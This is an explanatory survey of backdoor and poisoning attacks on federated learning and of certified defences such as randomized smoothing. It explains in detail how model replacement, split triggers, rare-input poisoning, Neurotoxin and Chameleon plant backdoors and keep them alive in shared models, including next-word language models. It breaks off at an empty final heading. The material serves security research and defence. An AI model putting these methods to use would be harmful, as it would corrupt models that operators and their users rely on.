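# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and certified robustness through model-weight smoothing

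## Federated learning, backdoors and what a certificate promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, called a "client", trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. What people type on their phones is ideal for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but it includes their passwords. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems of this kind at Google, Apple and Meta.

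Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot see what the clients do. A client can train on falsified examples or send back model updates that no honest training would produce, and with millions of phones taking part, nobody can be sure that every client is honest. A few dishonest clients can in these ways plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's answer on inputs the attacker chooses.

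### One round of federated averaging

The usual way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) call the most widely employed method in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t, the server holds a global model w_(t−1), which is a long list of numbers called weights. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues tested for reading handwritten digits has 199,210 weights.

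The server sends w_(t−1) to the clients, or to a random selection of them. Each client takes a small batch of its own examples and works out which way to nudge every weight so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. It nudges the weights, takes another batch and repeats. After some number of these steps its weights have moved away from the ones it received, and the difference is its update:

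update_i = (client i's weights after local training) − w_(t−1)

The client sends this update to the server, and the server computes the new global model:

w_t = w_(t−1) + Σ p_i × update_i

Each p_i is a client's share in the average. The shares are never negative and sum to 1. McMahan and colleagues set each share in proportion to the client's number of training examples.

Suppose 20 clients have equal shares, so every p_i is 0.05, and one weight is currently 0.40. Nineteen clients send an update of +0.02 and the twentieth sends −0.10. The sum is 0.05 × (19 × 0.02 − 0.10) = 0.014, so the weight becomes 0.414. If the twentieth client had also sent +0.02, the weight would have become 0.420. Its update differed from the others by 0.12 and shifted the result by a twentieth of that. Averaging dilutes every client's update in this way, but the formula doesn't limit the size of an update, so an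 attacker can cancel the dilution by scaling up its update before sending it (model replacement).

### Backdoors

A backdoor is learned behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output on inputs with a certain trigger and leaves other inputs unaffected. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early and much-copied example, a street-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker, which was the trigger. The classifier worked as well as a clean one on signs without the sticker, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

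*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on "semantic" triggers, which occur naturally in a scene. For example, the model labels every car with a racing stripe a bird, or a keyboard completes a certain sentence with a word the attacker picked. The victim supplies the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the scene, or edit the image at the moment of use as a pixel pattern requires.

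Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. If it labels 900 of 1,000 striped cars "bird", the rate is 90 percent. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants both to be high. A model that labels everything "bird" has a perfect attack success rate, but its main-task accuracy is so low that its operator will discard it.

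Unlike backdoors, traditional data poisoning and Byzantine attacks do damage that an operator can find by watching main-task accuracy. Traditional data poisoning aims to change predictions over large parts of the input space, while Byzantine attacks, in which some participants behave arbitrarily, aim to keep training from converging. Defences against Byzantine clients often guarantee only that training converges, which is little help against backdoors because a backdoored model also converges.

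Attacks also differ in what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the attacker adds mislabelled, triggered examples to a client's local data and leaves the training procedure unchanged. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights that the client sends by changing the training procedure, editing the result, or both. This requires control of the client's software, which malware on a phone could provide. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found model poisoning far more effective in federated learning than poisoned data alone. An attacker can easily combine the two by training on triggered examples and then scaling up the resulting update.

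### Why the server often cannot look

Inspecting each update would let the server discard suspicious ones, but it would also expose users' private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, explain how this happens in a next-word predictor. Such a network commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one weight that training changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who can read the update can therefore tell which words the user recently typed.

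Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the clients' updates to the server but hides the individual ones. In its simplest form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and share the secret 40, they send 43 and −35. The server can't recover either client's value from the number it sent, but the sum is still 8. The full protocol does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that a masked value looks completely random, and adds steps for recovering the sum when phones drop out halfway.

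*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, put the practical limit of secure aggregation at hundreds of users per aggregation. Five years later Daly, Eichner and colleagues reported an efficient version that handled thousands of clients per round, and Google used it to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Secure aggregation protects clients from the server but does not protect the model from malicious clients. Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the server may try to inspect updates but that clients follow the rules, whereas a backdoor comes from clients who break them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes the attack easier, because the server can neither spot an odd update nor trace it to its sender. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum variant, starts from the same problem.

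Privacy does not always rule out inspection. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes a protocol that sorts clients into random subgroups and discloses part of the parameters, which is enough to look for outliers. In experiments, it markedly improved robustness to backdoors. But even a server that could read every update in full would face the problem that honest clients differ. If one person types mostly about cricket and another mostly about invoices, their updates point in different directions even though neither is malicious. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that such differences make poisoning easier and undermine several standard defences.

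*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's move to a newer system for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data and the model trains inside server hardware that keeps the operator from reading the data. An attacker who controls a phone in that system has no weights to alter, but could presumably still upload false data.

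### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

Most defences against backdoors are empirical. Researchers propose a rule for the server, run known attacks against it and report that the attacks fail. These tests are useful evidence that the rule stops those attacks, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows the rule and designs an attack to get around it.

The same thing has already happened in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly at test time that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts how stronger attackers broke many of the heuristic defences proposed there. A failed attack on such a defence shows only that one particular search found nothing.

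A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, would change the model's prediction on a particular test input. In federated learning, the proof compares a training run in which all clients are honest with one in which some clients altered part of their data. The limits apply to quantities such as the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poisoned and the size of the trigger. The certificate guarantees nothing about attacks that exceed these limits.

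A certified prediction can also be wrong, because the certificate proves only that no permitted attack can change the prediction. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius (the distance over which the guarantee holds) is at least a given value. A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists, because most methods that scale to large networks are conservative and sometimes fail to certify a prediction that no permitted attack could change.

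### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues obtained their certificates with a technique that others had proposed shortly before, and they proved the best possible guarantee for it. The technique turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixels of each, and returns the label that f gives most often.

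Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to x whose length is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. A wider voting margin gives a larger radius, which means an attacker must change the pixels more to alter the result. With σ = 0.5, a 60 to 40 split gives a radius of about 0.13, a 90 to 10 split gives 0.64, and a 99 to 1 split gives 1.16.

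The guarantee holds because an attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote cannot change much for any f. To make this exact, Cohen and colleagues consider all the classifiers that fit the observed vote and find the one for which the shift reduces the winner's share most. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the winner's share drops from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift and Φ turns positions on the bell curve back into probabilities. With two classes, the winner keeps its majority as long as this share stays above one half, which requires ‖δ‖ to be below σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). The formula for R gives the same value when p_B = 1 − p_A.

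The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it covers deep networks of any size. But it needs the probabilities, which nobody can compute exactly for such a network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound for p_A, so that the chance of certifying a false radius was at most 0.1 percent. The procedure abstained when the vote was too close. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, took 110 seconds.

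Their ImageNet results from 2019 show that accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. At a radius of 0.5, the best model had a certified accuracy of 49 percent and an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. At a radius of 3.0, the best model used four times as much noise, and the two figures fell to 12 and 44 percent. A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

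The argument does not require the noise to be added to images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states the guarantee for any function and any two noise distributions, with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues as a special case. The noise can also be added to the model's weights. In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) leave the test input unchanged and take a vote among many noisy copies of the global model. The distance between the weights produced by an attacked training run and those an honest run would have produced must then stay small.

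### Convex loss

Whether that distance stays small depends partly on the shape of the loss. Training is like a marble rolling downhill on a landscape where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, and two marbles released at different points in it never drift further apart. A straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, so every local minimum is also a global one. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of input features into a probability, has a convex loss.

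When a loss function is convex, the average of two models never has a higher loss than the worse of the two. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and two networks with only slightly different starting weights can end up with very different final weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their weights. When the networks started from different random weights, the averaged network performed poorly. When they started from the same random weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either parent. Federated averaging relies on this effect, since every client starts each round from the same global model. However, the effect was observed in particular networks, and McMahan and colleagues caution that for non-convex losses in general, an average of models can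 be arbitrarily bad.

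## Experiments on planting a backdoor from a few clients

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first used data poisoning to try to plant a backdoor through one dishonest client. Averaging cancelled most of the client's update, and the rest soon disappeared from the global model. The attack worked once they scaled up the update, a method called model replacement.

### The arithmetic of model replacement

Let X be the backdoored model that the attacker wants the server to end up with, and p the attacker's share in the average. Without scaling, the attacker would send X − w_(t−1). With a scale factor γ it sends γ × (X − w_(t−1)), and the server computes

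w_t = w_(t−1) + pγ × (X − w_(t−1)) + H

H is the sum of the honest clients' updates, each multiplied by its share. The product pγ is the weight of the attacker's update in the new model. With 20 equal clients, p is 0.05, so a scale factor γ of 10 raises the weight to 0.5, and the attacker pulls the global model halfway to X. A factor of 20 raises the weight to 1, which cancels the old weights and leaves w_t = X + H.

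In the earlier example, the single weight stood at 0.40. The nineteen honest clients each send +0.02, so H is 0.019. The attacker wants the weight to become 0.30.

| Scale factor γ | Attacker sends | Weight of its update | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.414 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 0.369 |
| 20 | −2.00 | 1 | 0.319 |

Even full replacement misses the attacker's target by 0.019, which is H. When the global model has nearly converged, the honest clients' updates can almost cancel. If ten honest clients send +0.02 and nine send −0.02, H falls to 0.001 and the weight becomes 0.301.

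Replacement therefore works best late in training. In the early rounds, all honest clients learn the same things, such as frequent words or basic shapes, so their updates point the same way and H is large. Later, each update mostly reflects the quirks of one client's data, and these quirks cancel out. An attacker can't choose when the server picks the attacker's client. But operators keep training a model after they deploy it, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, so if the attacker waits, the server will pick that client in late rounds.

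*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice, because it assumes a more powerful attacker than poisoning over many rounds does.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how much its update counts toward the global model. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an unscaled update counted for one hundredth, so the attacker had to multiply it by 100 to replace the global model fully. Smaller scaling factors still gave a high attack success rate, and much larger ones did not ruin main-task accuracy.

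### The first experiments

Their image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients per round to train a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, with 2.7 million weights. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars "bird" and tried three triggers: green paint (30 images in the data set), racing stripes (21) and a striped wall behind the car (12). Only the attacker held images with these features. For text, the researchers treated 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with 100 per round, and trained a next-word predictor with 10 million weights. The trigger was the opening of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", which the attacker wanted the model to complete with "delicious".

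A single attacker in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent in both tasks without reducing main-task accuracy. Poisoned data without scaling failed under the same conditions. The attacker could also plant ten sentences at once, each with a success rate of at least 90 percent, and lose less than 1 percent of main-task accuracy. The image result is weak evidence about striped cars in general, because the researchers measured it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, which they had kept out of the attacker's training data.

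They also let attackers take part whenever the server selected them, and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using model replacement with 1 percent of the clients did as well as one who only poisoned data with 20 percent. In word prediction, model replacement with 0.01 percent of the clients, about eight users, was enough for an average success rate of 50 percent. The paper gives two different figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this. The introduction puts it at 400 of 80,000, which is fifty times as many as model replacement needed, and the results section puts it at 2.5 percent, or about 2,000.

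Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, scaled up updates as well, but with a narrower aim. They wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture, with no trigger involved. Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a three-layer convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. The malicious client trained on a picture of a sandal with the label "sneaker" and multiplied its update by ten. After the third round the global model was highly confident that the sandal was a sneaker. Training was due to stop at 91 percent accuracy or after 40 rounds, and the model still converged to good accuracy on ordinary pictures. (The same network reaches 91.7 percent when one machine trains it on all the data.)

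There was only one target picture, so this result measures the model's confidence in a single wrong answer and isn't comparable with an attack success rate. The malicious client also took part in every round, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the effect would otherwise fade. A server that could read individual updates would have detected the simple version of the attack, because the malicious client's model did much worse on validation data than the global model.

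### Splitting the trigger among clients

In 2019, Xie, Huang, Chen and Li proposed a different use of several attackers, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). The trigger is a pattern of four short bars near the corner of an image, and each of four malicious clients trains on examples that show only one bar. After the server averages the clients' updates, the global model responds to the full pattern. Their paper reported that DBA was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by one client that trained on the whole trigger. Many later attacks used the same design, and DBA became a standard test for new defences.

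In *SoK*, a review that includes its own experiments, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) object that this comparison changed two things at once. DBA splits the trigger, but it also uses four attackers instead of the baseline's one, so more poisoned updates reach the server. None of the nineteen studies of distributed backdoors they reviewed compared a split trigger with a complete one sent by the same attackers.

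The experiments measured the effect of adding attackers separately from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. The setup had 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. During an attack period of 200 rounds, either one client attacked with the full trigger, four clients each used the full trigger, or four clients each used one piece of it. Over 875 training runs, mostly on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding attackers always raised the attack success rate, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among the four attackers, instead of giving each the full trigger, changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

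Lian and colleagues also reran a test from the DBA paper in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, every version reached a success rate of 90 to 98 percent after the last injection. A hundred rounds later, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had injected once, in line with the original claim. But four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the single attacker. One attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so DBA's apparent strength came from the number of injections.

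Splitting can still help if the pieces lie far apart. When the researchers moved the four bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the complete one on three data sets, though they treat this result as exploratory. They also found that a model trained on pieces often responds to one piece alone. The best single piece achieved a median of 86 percent of the full trigger's success rate in these models, compared with 19 percent in models trained on the complete trigger. An operator who tests a repaired model only with the full pattern could therefore miss pieces that still work. The experiments cover only patches on images, so triggers in text may behave differently.

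### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, returned to semantic triggers, like the striped cars, and chose inputs so unusual that honest clients hardly ever have them. They call these "edge cases" and define an edge-case set as one containing only inputs whose probability under the data distribution is at most some small p. The attacker mislabels these inputs and mixes them with ordinary examples. They tested the attack on five tasks, each starting from a partly trained model.

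| Data | Model | Clients (per round) | Starting accuracy | Rare inputs and the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-9 | 200 (10) | 77.68% | Southwest Airlines planes, "truck" |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | LeNet | 3,383 (30) | 88% | Sevens from old Swedish church records, "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-11 | 1,000 (10) | 69.02% | People in traditional Cretan dress, an unrelated label |
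| Sentiment140 tweets | LSTM | 1,948 (10) | 75% | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos, "negative" |
| Reddit posts | LSTM | 80,000 (100) | 18.86% | Sentences about Athens, a negative next word |

The attacks succeeded on all five tasks when 0.5 to 1 percent of the clients were malicious. Data poisoning alone was enough, although it had failed in the 2018 experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures partly to attackers putting too few backdoor examples in their data. Few users would encounter such a backdoor, but those who did would tend to belong to the same small group, such as people who wear a certain dress or write their sevens in a certain way.

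The paper also contains a theorem that ties backdoors to adversarial examples. Suppose that for each of k rare inputs, some change of length less than ε would make a clean network give the attacker's label. Then a change to the weights of one layer has the same effect on the unaltered inputs. It leaves the layer's output for ordinary inputs exactly as it was, and moves the output for the rare inputs to where the altered versions would have landed. The size of this change to the weights is at most

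ε × √k / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that lists the layer's activations for all the examples. It is close to zero when one example's activations are nearly a combination of the others'. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending a model against backdoors is at least as hard as defending it against adversarial examples, which nobody knows how to do in general.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. The proof covers fully connected networks and requires ρ to be above zero, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, including ordinary ones. Few networks trained on 50,000 images are that wide. The theorem also shows only that the backdoored weights exist, and an attacker would still have to get the server to adopt them.

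### A single client with about five chances

By 2025 researchers were testing much weaker attackers. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control of one client out of 100. The server selected ten clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the malicious client would take part about five times on average. The attacker knew nothing about the server's defences or the other clients' updates, and poisoned only the malicious client's data.

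DOPA makes up for these limits by designing a better trigger. A model doesn't associate an ordinary trigger, such as a plain coloured square, with the target label until the attacker trains it to, and honest training then works against that association. The attacker therefore makes several copies of the current global model and briefly trains each one on different parts of the attacker's data and at a different learning rate, to imitate how honest clients might change the model. The attacker then adjusts the trigger's pixels until all the copies tend to give the target label. A trigger that works on every copy is more likely to survive the next rounds of averaging.

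On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and plain averaging, DOPA's attack success rate was 100 percent over the ten rounds after the attack. Average main-task accuracy during the attack was almost unchanged, at 0.10 percentage points higher than in a run without it. On the harder Tiny ImageNet data set, the success rate was 78 percent and main-task accuracy fell by 0.18 points.

Some of this success does not depend on a backdoor. Qin and colleagues applied a finished DOPA trigger to a clean CIFAR-10 model, and it produced the target label 50.38 percent of the time. The trigger is thus partly an adversarial example, a pattern that fools ordinary models. The effect also appeared when the server used Krum, a rule that accepts only the update closest to the others. In some runs Krum rejected every malicious update, yet the success rate was still between 40 and 50 percent. On Tiny ImageNet the rate under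 Krum was below 1 percent, so the 78 percent under plain averaging there must come almost entirely from the backdoor.

All of DOPA's figures come from a single random seed, which matters because Lian and colleagues found that several of their attack variants succeeded or failed depending on the seed.

### Conditions that decide success

The share of malicious clients, which papers usually report, is only an indirect measure of an attack's strength. If attackers hold a fraction f of the clients and the server picks m clients at random, it receives f × m malicious updates per round on average. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, that is one malicious update every ten rounds. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, one of the eight malicious users would be picked about once every hundred rounds, but scaling the update made a single selection effective.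 In the original DBA image experiments with repeated attacks, by contrast, every attacker took part in every round, which would almost never happen under random selection.

Attacks that don't scale their updates depend much more on repetition. Qin and colleagues tested Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack that writes the backdoor into weights that honest training seldom changes. Over 50 rounds, its success rate was below 1 percent with one malicious client in 100 and 63.5 percent with ten. It did better with more rounds. Wang and colleagues varied the frequency of attacks from every round to one round in a hundred. Less frequent attacks took longer to plant the backdoor, but they still planted it gradually if training went on long enough.

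A backdoor is also weaker when honest clients hold the triggering inputs with correct labels, because their training counteracts it. Wang and colleagues gave honest clients none, half or 90 percent of the rare examples. The attack weakened as that share grew, though it was still fairly strong at half. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect the same effect explains why their striped-wall backdoor worked better than their green-car one. Green cars are closer to what honest clients' photographs already contain.

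Differences between the clients' data have a less uniform effect. Qin and colleagues tested A3FL, an attack that tunes its trigger against the global model alone, with one malicious client. Under plain averaging, its success rate was 99 percent when all clients had a fairly similar mix of classes, but fell to 17 percent when most clients had images from only a few classes. DOPA's stayed at almost 100 percent. Under Krum, the same change in the data raised A3FL's success rate from 11 to 71 percent. Qin and colleagues explain that honest updates scatter so widely when clients' data differ this much that a malicious one no longer stands out. So, at least for this attack, the common view that varied data make poisoning easier fits servers that filter out unusual updates better than it fits plain averaging.

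Large models are easier to backdoor than small ones. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor was easier to plant in a wide version of their CIFAR-10 network than in a thin one. Their tweet classifier was easy to backdoor when its internal layers had 100 units or more, and harder as they made the layers smaller. An operator could use a smaller model as a defence, but the smaller models were also worse at their main task.

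## Experiments on how long a backdoor survives

An attacker seldom controls a client forever. Once the malicious updates stop, the server averages only honest ones, and in most experiments the attack success rate falls. Some backdoors faded within a dozen rounds, but others still worked after a thousand. How long a backdoor lasts also matters for certificates, because CRFL's proof assumes that later honest rounds gradually remove an attack's effect.

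### Why backdoors fade

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy model to explain why backdoors fade. The whole backdoor sits in one weight, which honest training had settled at 0.40 and the attacker moved to 0.30. If predictions on the honest clients' data depend on this weight, their updates push it back towards 0.40 and the backdoor disappears. If they hardly depend on it, the weight stays close to 0.30 and the backdoor survives. Real backdoors involve many weights, and honest updates can overwrite them in any later round. But a small number of weights account for most of an honest update's length, so the rest barely move in any one round.

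How long a backdoor survives also depends on the honest clients' images. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that labels cars in front of a striped wall "bird". The attacker had seven such images and replaced the global model in round 3,000. After that, only honest clients trained, on data from which Dai and Li had removed certain kinds of image. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed all other cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing anything else made little difference.

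Their explanation is that an ordinary car looks much like a car in front of a striped wall, so the network processes the two similarly. When a client trains on the ordinary car with the label "car", the network also becomes more likely to label the striped-wall car "car" again. Honest clients' images of birds help preserve the backdoor because they maintain the features that the attacker has tied to the trigger. Without these images, the backdoor is more vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an ability once training no longer includes examples of it.

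The backdoor became weaker and shorter-lived as Dai and Li put more striped-wall images in each of the attacker's training batches. A model that trains only on striped-wall images never learns to distinguish them from ordinary cars, so training by the next honest client with ordinary cars quickly erases the backdoor.

### Measures of persistence

The most common measure is the lifespan, which Zhang and colleagues define as the number of rounds from when the attackers leave until the attack success rate drops below a threshold, usually 50 percent. Their written definition uses the first drop below the threshold, but their formula uses the last round above it. If the rate dips to 48 percent in round 40, recovers, and falls below 50 percent for good in round 60, the lifespan is 40 by the written definition and 59 by the formula. Dai and Li use the formula.

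In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) count the rounds until a backdoor's success rate falls and stays below each of five thresholds, from 50 down to 20 percent. They also count the rounds until the rate stops fluctuating, since it can settle well above zero. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead measure the success rate after a fixed delay, for an attack that trains on many combinations of a trigger's pieces. On a set of German traffic signs, its success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50 percent above the baseline's.

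The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack A reaches a success rate of 100 percent and then loses 2 percent of its current value each round, while attack B reaches 60 percent and loses 1 percent each round. Suppose also that the loss is proportional to the size of the honest updates. These updates depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and tend to be larger early in training.

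| Invented example | Round in which success falls below 50% | Below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 35 | 69 |
| Attack B | 19 | 88 |
| A, with the honest learning rate halved | 69 | 138 |
| A, planted early, when honest updates are twice as large | 17 | 34 |

Attack A lasts longer than attack B at the 50 percent threshold, but B lasts longer at 25 percent. At the 50 percent threshold, A survives 17 to 69 rounds, depending on conditions unrelated to its design. A lifespan therefore means little without a baseline attack run under the same conditions.

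The choice of threshold also affects published results. On the Sentiment140 tweets, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 75 percent because guessing between the two labels would already give 50 percent. They report that Neurotoxin doubled the baseline's lifespan. With a threshold of 60 percent, they report lifespans of 416 rounds for Neurotoxin and 278 for the baseline, a factor of 1.5.

### Neurotoxin

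Neurotoxin is designed to put the backdoor in weights that honest updates will not overwrite. The attacker assumes that the next honest updates will resemble the global model's change in the previous round, so it identifies the k percent of weights that changed most in that round. It then trains on poisoned data as usual, but cancels any change to those weights at every step. This adds one line of code to an existing attack.

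The value of k has to be small. On one Reddit trigger, the baseline attack had a lifespan of 44 rounds, and blocking between 1 and 5 percent of the weights raised this to between 122 and 197 rounds. Blocking 45 percent cut it to 6, because the remaining weights were not enough to learn the backdoor well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on ten tasks in text and image classification. The server picked ten devices per round and shortened any update above a maximum length, a defence called norm clipping. One device was malicious in each attack round. The baseline was the same attack with no weights blocked. The lifespans below use the 50 percent threshold.

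| Task | Attack rounds | Baseline lifespan | Neurotoxin lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, insult after "People in (place) are" | 40 | 11 | 67 |
| Reddit, insult after "Roads in (place) are" | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| Reddit, the same roads trigger | 100 | 159 | 173 |
| Reddit, a single common word as trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10, one class mislabelled as another | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled as another | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

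Neurotoxin's advantage was largest where the baseline faded fastest. Honest clients constantly change the weights that common phrases use, so avoiding those weights helped a lot. The gain shrank to 9 percent with the roads trigger and a longer attack, and it was also small on film reviews and on a mix of handwritten letters and digits. The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give 405 rounds for Neurotoxin against the same baseline of 116.

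Adding a little random noise to the model on the server reduced Neurotoxin's lifespan on another Reddit trigger from 70 rounds to 41, and the baseline's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Neurotoxin's lifespan fell more because noise affects all weights equally, including those that updates from honest clients leave unchanged.

These attacks were stronger than their overall share of updates suggests. The forty malicious updates were only 0.2 percent of the roughly 22,000 that the server received over the whole training run, but they were one in ten of those it received during the attack. If the server selected devices at random, an attacker would need to control 800 of the 8,000 devices in the Reddit task to average one in ten. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to such schedules in general in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. If the server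 picks 10 percent of clients at random each round, the chance that it picks a given client five times in a row is one in 100,000.

*PerDoor* (2022) develops the idea further with an attack that also targets weights that change little from round to round, and reports an average of 10.5 times the persistence of traditional methods. Independent tests of Neurotoxin, starting with those of Dai and Li, gave mixed results.

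### Chameleon

Dai and Li designed Chameleon around their finding about cars and birds. An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer then picks a label from them. The attacker first trains the part that produces the features, so that the features of triggered images move closer to those of the target class and farther from those of their true class. The attacker then freezes that part and trains only the last layer. Honest clients who later train on birds help preserve the features that the backdoor uses.

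The experiments had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and a server that used norm clipping. One malicious client took part in every attack round, starting in round 1,800. After 230 attack rounds on CIFAR-10, the striped-wall backdoor had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three other attacks. For cars with racing stripes, the lifespans were 264 and 70 rounds. Dai and Li attribute these shorter lifespans to differences in the stripes' colour and position from car to car.

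On CIFAR-100, the trigger was a black background behind a bicycle. Chameleon's backdoor lasted 661 rounds, the baseline's 133 and Neurotoxin's 112. Stronger defences shortened all three. When the server added Krum to norm clipping, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 72 rounds, the baseline's 57 and Neurotoxin's 53. With FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and adds noise, Chameleon's lasted 102 rounds, the baseline's 17 and Neurotoxin's 30.

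Neurotoxin did not outlast the plain attack in two of these three comparisons, but it did with some other triggers. It lasted 60 rounds against the plain attack's 40 when the trigger was faint noise blended into the whole image, and 949 against 627 when a pixel pattern changed the label of only certain classes. On the bicycle task, Chameleon's advantage over Neurotoxin shrank when the data were divided more unevenly among the clients. Chameleon's lifespan fell from 661 rounds to 261, while Neurotoxin's rose from 112 to 230.

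Results differ even more in later comparisons. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker one of 100 clients and let the server pick it at random during 100 rounds, which yields about ten malicious updates. After those rounds, success rates on CIFAR-10 without a defense were 67 percent for a plain attack, 64 percent for Neurotoxin and 49 percent for Chameleon. Under FLAME, all three were below 1 percent. These figures measure how well the attacks planted a backdoor, not how long it lasted. In a separate test with three malicious clients, the backdoors planted by Neurotoxin and Chameleon also faded rapidly after the attack.

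Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost the reverse in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. With a quarter of the clients malicious, Neurotoxin reached a 95 percent success rate under FLAME and Chameleon reached 97 percent. The larger share of malicious clients, 25 percent rather than 1 percent, could easily account for this. It is harder to explain why norm clipping reduced Neurotoxin's success rate to 10 percent, since the original experiments all used that defence. The lifespans reported in 2022 and 2023 are therefore real results for particular set-ups, but not a reliable guide to others.

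### Attacks that lasted to the end of the experiment

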